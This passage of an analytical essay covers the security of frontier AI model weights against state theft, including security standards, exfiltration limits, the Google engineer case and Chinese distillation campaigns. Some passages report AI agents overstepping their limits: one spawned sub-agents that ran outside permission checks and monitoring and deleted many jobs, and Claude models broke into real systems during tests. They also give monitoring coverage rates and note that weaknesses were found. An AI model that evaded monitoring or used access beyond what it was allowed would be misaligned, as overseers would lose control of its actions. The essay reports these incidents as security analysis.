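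Rhetoric could still affect how hard a state tries to steal a model. Senior Americans who say that one company's next model will decide who rules the world are giving Beijing a reason to use one of its few top-priority operations against that company. If a government instead said that the model would be dangerous if stolen, without promising to dominate anyone with it, it would have just as good a reason to protect the model and might face a less determined attacker.

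Security is also less closely tied to racing than missile defence was to a first strike. A laboratory can restrict access to its weights without building faster, and it can let outsiders confirm what a data centre is doing without giving them a copy of the model. Confining weights to known data centres could help inspectors verify an agreement. Rivals have sometimes wanted each other's security measures to work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped to secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons in Russia. Hendrycks and colleagues use this precedent to argue that Washington should urge China to keep track of its own AI chips.

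A more careful explanation would not reassure China if everything else suggested hostile intent. Chinese leaders will judge American intentions partly by export controls and by how the US military uses the models, and few advocates of laboratory security want to give up either. But some security measures would alarm Chinese leaders much more than others. Requiring two people to approve access to model weights would look like a sensible precaution at almost any company, while moving the country's best researchers to a guarded desert compound would be hard to explain as anything except a weapons programme.

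## How well the laboratories are protected, and what more would cost

All these positions rest on assumptions about how well American laboratories are protected, and outsiders have little evidence about that. The most direct evidence is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, which placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, a level meant to stop criminals but not professional state operations. HuffPost Greece's *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that the newspaper's two unnamed sources knew the results of security assessments, and that Reuters could not verify their account. The sources may not have carried out the assessments themselves. RAND's scale is public, so anyone can use it to grade a company, even if RAND has not inspected that company's systems.

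Two former officials criticised the laboratories' security on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied the companies' security practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She now directs research at a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the laboratories could do a lot more and should be required to, without placing them at a particular level. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, and that companies and governments would have to keep working together on the problem.

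"Just below SL3" could describe a company that lacks five of the required security controls or one that lacks a hundred. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which RAND published in August 2026, specifies 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack. RAND designed the controls so that a company could put them in place within six to 12 months. If Rosen is right, the two companies could probably reach SL3 during 2027 without waiting for new technology.

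That would help against criminals, but much less against China. In an example from RAND (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance. So whether the companies are at SL3 or slightly below it matters less than whether they can stop a determined state, a question Anthropic had already answered.

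### What Anthropic admitted in August

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its second Risk Report, on the dangers its models pose. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's reading of the document, describes an appendix on the security of model weights. Anthropic's protections aim to stop cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders, or states that attack through a series of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those attackers.

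This is good evidence about Anthropic's security, because a company has little reason to understate it. It is weaker evidence about other laboratories, because Anthropic cannot inspect their systems and its admission is less embarrassing if their security is no better.

Anthropic calls this standard of protection ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. They differ most clearly on insiders. The only insiders ASL-3 originally excluded from the threats it covers were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for more capable models, to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insider threats, so a company that meets ASL-3 could easily fall a little short of SL3. This fits Rosen's assessment of Anthropic but has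 no bearing on OpenAI.

The appendix lists ten security controls, including limits on how much data can leave Anthropic's network and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. Anthropic also allows only approved software to run and makes privileged users of its cloud systems prove their identity again every hour. These are sensible measures, but the public version blacks out caveats on six of the ten without showing which six. The redactions may well be justified, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but they leave readers unable to tell which controls work as described.

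In 2024, RAND named seven measures that laboratories should adopt first, and said that none was in wide use but all were feasible within a year. Anthropic's ten controls include some of these, such as tighter access to weights and several layers of defence. They do not include confidential computing, one of RAND's seven, which protects data while a chip is processing it. Anthropic may use it anyway, because nothing suggests that the ten are a complete list.

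Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons:

- It keeps adding computing power from different providers, and some of them have better security than others.
- Attackers gain from better AI models sooner than defenders do.
- The more successfully a company blocks other ways of getting at its models, the more attractive it becomes to steal the weights.

To limit unauthorised distillation, Anthropic checks who its customers are and shortens or paraphrases some of the reasoning its models display, so that a rival learns less from copying it. When the company tested these defences by training other models on its own records, they made the copies clearly worse at coding and hacking tasks, though the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic admits that the defences are "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get round them. If they improve, a rival that used to learn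 from Claude's answers will have more reason to steal the model's weights. Measures against distillation therefore need to be accompanied by better protection for weights, or they may partly replace distillation with theft.

### The contractors and Mythos Preview

The Risk Report also says that in April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside data-labelling companies had gained unauthorised access to models their work did not involve. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors could access models this way for several weeks, and Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not take any weights or customer data, or break into the company's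 main networks.

The contractors could ask the model questions but could not copy its weights. That is a much smaller loss than a theft of weights, but it could still have been serious. Anthropic treats a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and ends up with a noticeably better model. Over two weeks, that is about 700 transcripts a day, which a simple program could collect. There is no sign that the contractors did this. But the case weakens the argument that a laboratory can fully protect a model against copying by not releasing it, because a single mistake may give outside contractors access to an unreleased model.

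In a larger failure on the same platforms, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors used Anthropic's models with the filters against biological weapons switched off, in about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people. Anthropic writes that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors during this period. It later reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. For security against states, though, the number of people matters most, because a foreign intelligence service that wanted to use the models without these filters would not have needed to recruit a senior researcher.

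### How Anthropic found out

An outside tip alerted Anthropic to the contractors. The company found out about two other problems in 2026 in similarly indirect ways.

In one case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without permission checks and outside Anthropic's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

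Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the other case, three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests because an outside firm's test environment had mistakenly given them internet access. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had this unintended access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

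These cases are fairly good evidence that unusual activity can go unnoticed at a leading laboratory for weeks. They are weaker evidence that a theft of weights would go unnoticed, because Anthropic monitors access to weights separately and more closely. Its 2024 plans included regular checks of who had opened the weight files, and decoy files of fake weights that nobody would have a legitimate reason to open. Successful monitoring also tends to be less interesting to read about than failures, so a list of incidents may underrepresent it.

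Monitoring of AI agents seems less thorough. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's main monitoring system checks 25% of the more consequential actions that common coding agents take on its internal systems, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. An employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Monitoring matters for theft as well as accidents, because an attacker who took control of an agent would gain its access to sensitive systems, and the agent's actions might be hard to distinguish from its normal work.

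Anthropic looks bad partly because it has disclosed more than its competitors. The Next Web observes that none of them has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic is less secure.

### What the other companies promise

The public evidence on the other developers' security is mostly promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the companies' voluntary safety policies and finds that 11 of them address the security of model weights. The policies of nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

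Companies' promises to protect model weights can be very vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the Canadian company Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The median was 21% in the part that includes security against theft. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a significant step or would take it "as appropriate", and they tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of naming them in advance. Several judged their own risk relative to what competitors were doing, which could let the whole industry become laxer.

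Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written policies, not their security, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't show how secure it is. A company with a vague policy could have excellent security, or the reverse. The grading standard was also high for a young industry, but a company that combined the best parts of all 12 policies would have scored 54%, so more specific promises were clearly possible. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published policy now risks a fine of up to $1 million, which gives the promises some force but also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. It is unclear what counts as a violation.

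The policies also change often. Anthropic completely rewrote its own in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. Under the original version, a model that crossed a threshold would trigger stricter safeguards, including against theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. There is a reasonable case for this, since no company can reach the highest security levels alone. But it makes the policy less useful to anyone who wants to know what Anthropic will do if its competitors do nothing.

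### What SL5 would require

The gap between present security and a level that might stop a top-priority Chinese operation became much clearer in March 2026, when the SL5 Task Force finished a first draft of a standard for that level. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Its acknowledgements name OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief among the contributors, but this does not commit either company to anything.

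The draft is mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The protected network is for developing, training and using models inside the company, so the draft partly avoids the question of whether anyone can serve models to the public at SL5.

Within this isolated network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", small zones containing the only machines that can read them. Software could run in an enclave only after testing and approval, and researchers could not write and run code there interactively. This would be a big change for people who study how a model works internally, because they often try a few lines of code, look at the result and try something else. Under the draft, each attempt would have to be tested first. The rest of the protected network would have looser rules so that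 people and AI systems could experiment there.

Each enclave would also have to fit inside a single facility. If researchers needed to move more data between enclaves than a strict limit allowed, somebody would have to carry it on encrypted disks. This could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, or at least require very different methods. Thiergart and colleagues would like to know whether long-distance connections could be safe enough to relax the rule. They are not sure that any connection could resist an attack by a state, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers.

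The buildings would follow the rules for rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling would form a continuous barrier shielded against radio signals, and everyone would enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Wireless devices would be forbidden, and windows allowed only where safety codes required them. Governments already know how to build such rooms, so this part mainly needs money and time rather than new technology, though the rules may need adapting for a large AI data centre. Staff in San Francisco could still work on the network from there, but only in an office that met the same standard, not from home.

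The chips are a harder problem, because part of what the draft requires does not exist yet. At SL5, an AI chip would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the computer around it or had physical access to the chip. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial chipmakers generally do not try to defend against physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so laboratories would have to persuade chipmakers to include them well before the chips were needed. Laboratories could instead run only a small set of carefully checked programs on existing chips, which would avoid the wait but make it harder to try new ideas.

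For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere what mattered most for AI security. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing and using weights, which still has to be designed and built, came eighth.

Vetting depends more on authority than on technology. The draft sorts employees into five tiers, with more thorough background checks for those with more access. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people would always have to be present. But a company cannot investigate people the way a government can for a security clearance, and Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether private vetting would be good enough. If it were not, laboratories would need the government's help and vetting would take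 longer, so new researchers might wait months before starting the work they were hired to do.

A less obvious gap is that training data, software and documents from outside could contain material designed to corrupt a model or sabotage research. Under the draft, laboratories would hold all incoming files in a separate area until they had passed screening. However, nobody yet knows how to detect malicious material reliably, and Thiergart and colleagues describe the best available defences as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A laboratory could therefore pay for full screening, accept delays to every new dataset and piece of software, and still not be adequately protected.

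Some of the remaining measures already exist on a small scale. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) mentions Claude Gov, a version of Claude that runs on Amazon's cloud systems for secret and top-secret work. Its users all have security clearances and work on approved networks. A company can therefore run a finished model in a highly restricted environment. But the most capable version of Claude Gov was based on an older and weaker model than Anthropic's best, and running a finished model is much easier than developing a new one. Anthropic also said that it did not monitor how people used Claude Gov, so the isolation reduced oversight.

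### Slowing down a copy

Limits on how fast data can leave are probably the easiest of these defences to understand. If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up one byte, the file is about a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The table shows how long the file takes to leave at different speeds, and how much text could leave at each speed if each token takes four bytes.

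| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Text the same connection could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | About 31 million tokens per second |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | About 3.1 million tokens per second |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | About 310,000 tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days | About 31,000 tokens per second |

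The slowest connection gives the defenders time to notice a theft. If they take a week, a thief will have copied less than 8% of the file at one megabit per second, but could have copied the whole file 75 times at one gigabit per second.

This defence suits a research laboratory better than a public service. At 50 tokens per second for each answer, one megabit per second supports about 600 answers at once, which might be enough for an internal team. A company writing a million answers at once would need about 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that speed a thief could copy the file out in under an hour and a half. The company could split its service among many separate sites with lower limits, but it would then have many more copies of the file to guard.

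The limit slows researchers as well as thieves. Sending a full terabyte of updated weights to another site once a day would require about 93 megabits per second, 93 times the strictest limit in the table. The SL5 draft therefore uses encrypted disks for large transfers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that sites training a model together might exchange their updates once a day by disk.

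The numbers also depend on favourable assumptions. If the file can be compressed to half its size, the 93 days become about 46. If a data centre has four connections, each limited to one megabit per second, a thief who can use all of them needs only 23 days. The limit does not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so laboratories need guards and rules about who may handle storage devices as well. It does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, because a one-megabyte document explaining how to train the model would take eight seconds to send at the slowest speed in the table.

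### The cost to research

Rosen told the Financial Times that the measures needed against China, such as isolated systems, stricter control of suppliers and limits on employees' access, could slow the improvement of models. According to UDN, she also said this would make the companies less competitive and have a real economic cost. Security experts attributed the present weaknesses to these drawbacks, as well as to the direct expense and a lack of government involvement.

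The size of the slowdown would depend mostly on how much research needs direct contact with the weights. If a fifth of a laboratory's work does, and the rules for weight enclaves make that work take twice as long, the same research programme would take 20% longer and the laboratory would lose about two months of progress a year. If the work in the enclaves took four times as long instead of twice, the laboratory would lose four and a half months. If only a twentieth of the work needed direct access and took twice as long, the loss would be less than three weeks.

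These proportions are invented, but they suggest that laboratories could make SL5 much less costly by designing their tools well. In 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers convenient software that would let them work without touching the weights directly. Tasks moved to such software no longer have to follow the strictest rules.

AI agents could change this calculation in either direction. A windowless building is no drawback for them, and a laboratory that relied on them would need fewer people with access. But they write code much faster than humans can check it, so requiring human review of every program would slow them more than it would slow human programmers. The SL5 draft tries to avoid this by letting agents run their experiments in confined spaces outside the enclaves. It treats agents as a type of insider threat but does not yet include measures aimed specifically at those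 that misbehave, which seems an important omission after the incidents of summer 2026.

Some of the most useful security measures are ones a laboratory cannot buy. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important priority, and a shared collection of security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective. They ranked specifications for testing AI companies' defences against realistic attacks as the second most cost-effective. The study discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests and would benefit from this recommendation. Independent reviewers checked the study for bias, and better tests would be useful anyway, because much of the present uncertainty comes from outsiders being unable to tell how secure the laboratories are.

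The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding that they need it. It does not expect them to take on all the expense and disruption immediately. A company could order the right chips and start on suitable buildings now, and leave most of the rules that slow researchers until later. This is a sensible compromise, but it works only if somebody recognises at least six months ahead that SL5 will be needed. A laboratory that waited until its model was obviously worth a top-priority operation would have to protect the model for six months with security that was not designed to stop such an operation.

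## What China has obtained so far by espionage and by copying outputs

The public record contains one proven theft of documents by an employee, detailed accusations that Chinese companies have collected model outputs on a huge scale, and no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The table summarizes that record as of early December 2026.

| What China may have obtained | Public evidence | What nobody has established |
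|---|---|---|
| Weights of a frontier model | No confirmed case | Whether a theft has gone unnoticed or undisclosed |
| Documents on Google's AI supercomputers | A jury convicted the engineer who took them | Whether anyone in China used them |
| Outputs of American models | Accusations by American companies and three US agencies, which the Chinese embassy rejects | How much went into training, and what Beijing knew |
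| Faster progress through copying | Indirect evidence | How many months it saves |

### The record on model weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025. RAND's count of one or perhaps two irreversible leaks is consistent with this, because a file that a developer has shared with outsiders can leak without a break-in.

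A year later the finding still appears to hold. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) summarises December news of weaknesses at the two companies that a state could exploit, but nobody in it claims that a state has done so. In June the security company CrowdStrike called China-affiliated hackers the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), though technology companies are a much larger group than AI laboratories.

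The more likely a theft is to become public, the more reassuring it is that none has been confirmed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model. The lack of a confirmed case should lower that estimate only to about 18% if nine in ten such thefts would stay secret, but to about 2% if nine in ten would become public. The first assumption seems closer to the truth, since a theft of weights is easy to miss and a company that noticed one might tell only the government.

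The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence. If Anthropic is right, several leading Chinese companies were using thousands of fake accounts in the summer of 2026 to collect Claude's answers. A company that had Claude's weights could produce as many answers as its chips allowed and see the model's full reasoning, and Anthropic could not cut it off. The companies therefore probably did not have the weights of the models they were copying. However, an intelligence agency could hold stolen weights without sharing them, and a company short of chips might prefer to have the answers generated in American data centres even if it had the weights.

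Other known security failures at AI companies have not been publicly linked to Beijing. The hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 saw discussions of research, and the contractors who gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026 could only use the model. Criminals have also stolen access from the laboratories' customers. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

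### The Google engineer

The best-documented theft from an American AI company required no hacking. Linwei Ding (not the political scientist Jeffrey Ding) joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

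News reports give different totals for what Linwei Ding took from Google because they count different things. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* mentions more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that a second indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, gives about 14,000 pages, presumably including many that prosecutors did not treat as trade secrets.

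The trade secrets described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not include an AI model, but they could still help a country under export controls, because better software and networking get more work out of the same number of chips.

Ding seems to have wanted the files mainly for his own business career. While he worked for Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and then founded another, Zhisuan. According to Mint, a Zhisuan document from November 2023 included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform. Late that year he applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors said that while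 he was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used his badge at Google so that he would appear to be in the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a charge that requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The US Department of Justice called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, and an FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets on behalf of China's government.

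On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that, during the months when he copied the files, Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to the talent programme after those months. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

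The seven convictions for stealing trade secrets remained. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. The prison term was above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

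The case can no longer be cited as proven espionage for the Chinese government. It is much better evidence of the danger from insiders. If a thief as inept as Ding could upload confidential files for about a year, a trained agent could presumably do at least as well. Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could open most of the documents. This did not persuade the jury, but it is worrying for security, since it means that many other people could have taken the documents too. The lawyers also said there was no evidence that anyone had made commercial use of the material, so its value to China remains unknown.

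### What one model can learn from another

Chinese companies are much more widely accused of distilling American models than of espionage. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, and how much the companies can gain from it depends on the stage of training at which they use those answers.

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which gives it broad knowledge. The developer then shows it good solutions to imitate and sets it difficult problems, rewarding it when it solves them. CNAS describes four ways in which a stronger model can help:

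- It writes new examples for the student model to learn from.
- It sets out its reasoning step by step, so that the student can learn how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is.
- It removes errors and duplicates from a training set.
- It grades the student's own attempts.

Grading is the least obvious of these, and may become the most valuable. A simple program can check a sum, but checking whether a large program has been translated correctly into another programming language takes a very capable model. A student model that tries many solutions and learns from the best-graded ones can also find solutions its teacher never demonstrated, so "copying outputs" is a slightly misleading description of what these companies do.

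A student model trained on a teacher model's answers does not receive the teacher's weights, architecture or training software. Its developer still needs a good starting model, competent engineers and enough chips to train on the answers. The student learns most about the subjects its developer asked about, although Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that gains in reasoning carry over to other subjects. In Anthropic's own research, a distilled model could become better at dangerous biology and hacking even when the collected answers contained little about either.

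A model trained on another model's outputs does not automatically acquire its safeguards. If the developer collects only useful answers, the training data contains no refusals, and a developer that wants the new model to refuse harmful requests must train it to do so separately. If the developer then publishes the weights, people who download them get many of the original model's skills without the monitoring that surrounds the original.

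### The accusations of 2026

American companies had complained about Chinese distillation since early 2025 but published the first detailed figures only in February 2026. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude through more than 24,000 fake accounts. OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written software to collect its models' outputs and found ways around its restrictions. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* says that Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models but did not name the companies responsible.

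The campaigns against Claude had different aims. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and used Claude largely as a grader, while Moonshot wanted to teach its models to use tools. MiniMax, which accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, was most interested in coding. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba, a much larger company, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them. The last column of the table divides each count by the length of the period it covers.

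| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

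The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models, probably to keep the customers' exchanges for training, and that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors.

The totals depend heavily on the length of the period they cover. DeepSeek collected answers more than three times as fast as Moonshot, though its total is only about half as large. Period length could also explain the different figures for Alibaba. Its campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so ten days could add almost 30 million, and a total in the tens of millions published in June would be compatible with 151 million by the end of July. The largest figure grew more than ninefold between the February and September disclosures, but this doesn't show that distillation grew as much, because the disclosures cover different companies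 and periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting the campaigns.

Exchanges also vary in how much training material they provide. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic says that DeepSeek did the same with some customers, and that both companies also used such exchanges for training.

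This arrangement exposed secrets to an American company. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of one person from cameras across Chengdu. A DeepSeek user's requests contained working credentials for a Russian government database. Neither user had any reason to think that Anthropic could read their requests.

On 8 September the US government made its own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called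 distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also said Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning.

### How far to trust the accusers

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the advisory a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI. None of the six companies immediately answered Bloomberg's requests for comment, Shepard reports. Readers therefore have a very detailed account from one side and hardly any from the other, though the companies' silence is not an admission.

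Most of the figures come from companies that compete with those they accuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lose customers to cheap Chinese models, and Anthropic also campaigns for tighter export controls. The agencies are not neutral either, since they work for one of the two rival governments, and they published two to three weeks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. They may also have relied partly on the companies' data, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation than it seems.

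Anthropic can count the traffic on its own service, so its totals are probably about right. It has to rely more on inference to identify the company behind that traffic and what the company did with the answers. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, and in some cases it may have good reason, because the accused companies used Claude to build their distillation systems. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, so Anthropic could presumably read the instructions.

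The advisory appears to contain careless mistakes. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on answers it collected between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the sources they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Later versions of R1 and V3 could have been trained on these newer models, but DeepSeek could not have collected their answers by mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have used without fraud. These mistakes don't discredit the whole accusation, but the agencies published no evidence that would let outsiders correct them.

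The agencies' claim that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 also needs more support. Anthropic reported that Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to the weaker Opus models. The only attempt to copy Fable described in its report was an unsuccessful one by Zhipu, which targeted the model's hacking skills. The agencies may know something that Anthropic did not publish. But Kimi K3 came out only weeks after Fable 5, so Fable's answers could probably have affected only the last stages of Kimi K3's training.

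Some evidence of distillation comes from people who are not competitors. CNAS cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread. These statements and the separate accounts of three American companies make it very likely that large-scale distillation has happened. The exact volumes and the role of the Chinese state are much less certain.

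CNAS suggests that the campaigns may have been coordinated, because three companies with different aims used similar methods. Anthropic later found that some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a simpler explanation may be that the companies used the same resellers. The agencies say the government was "likely" aware, but they don't say it gave orders. Beijing can benefit either way. According to Just Security, researchers have found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

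Chinese companies are not alone in training on a competitor's outputs. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. American laboratories also trained their models on material from the internet, often without its owners' permission. This weakens the claim that training on someone else's work without asking is a peculiarly Chinese practice, though it does not excuse the fake accounts and stolen payment cards that Anthropic describes.

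### How much of China's progress copying explains

A Chinese developer could in principle measure what distillation adds by training the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without them, and comparing the results. CNAS explains that outsiders lack the starting model, its training data and the collected answers, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at full scale.

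So people have to infer the effect of distillation from less direct evidence. In limited measurements of publicly available distilled models, the research group Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved scores on particular tests. Anthropic says it got substantial gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. CNAS adds that for capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, distilling on this scale would be a remarkable mistake if it did not help. That is a persuasive argument that distillation helps, but the advantage could be small, since a company may reasonably pay for a small advantage if it is cheap enough.

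The volume of data also suggests that the copied outputs were useful, though less so than CNAS implies. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of this exceeds "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens of example solutions that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for R1. A third would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as many, which is closer to one order of magnitude. Of the three companies, MiniMax had most of the exchanges, while DeepSeek and Moonshot had roughly 3 million between them.

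The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek got by distillation. At $10 per million tokens, buying as many tokens as R1's whole set of example solutions contains would cost $64,000, which would hardly change the total. The large expense is building the model that gives the answers, which American companies had already paid for. The $5.6 million figure is therefore a poor guide to what a country would have to spend to reach the same level without a more advanced rival to learn from.

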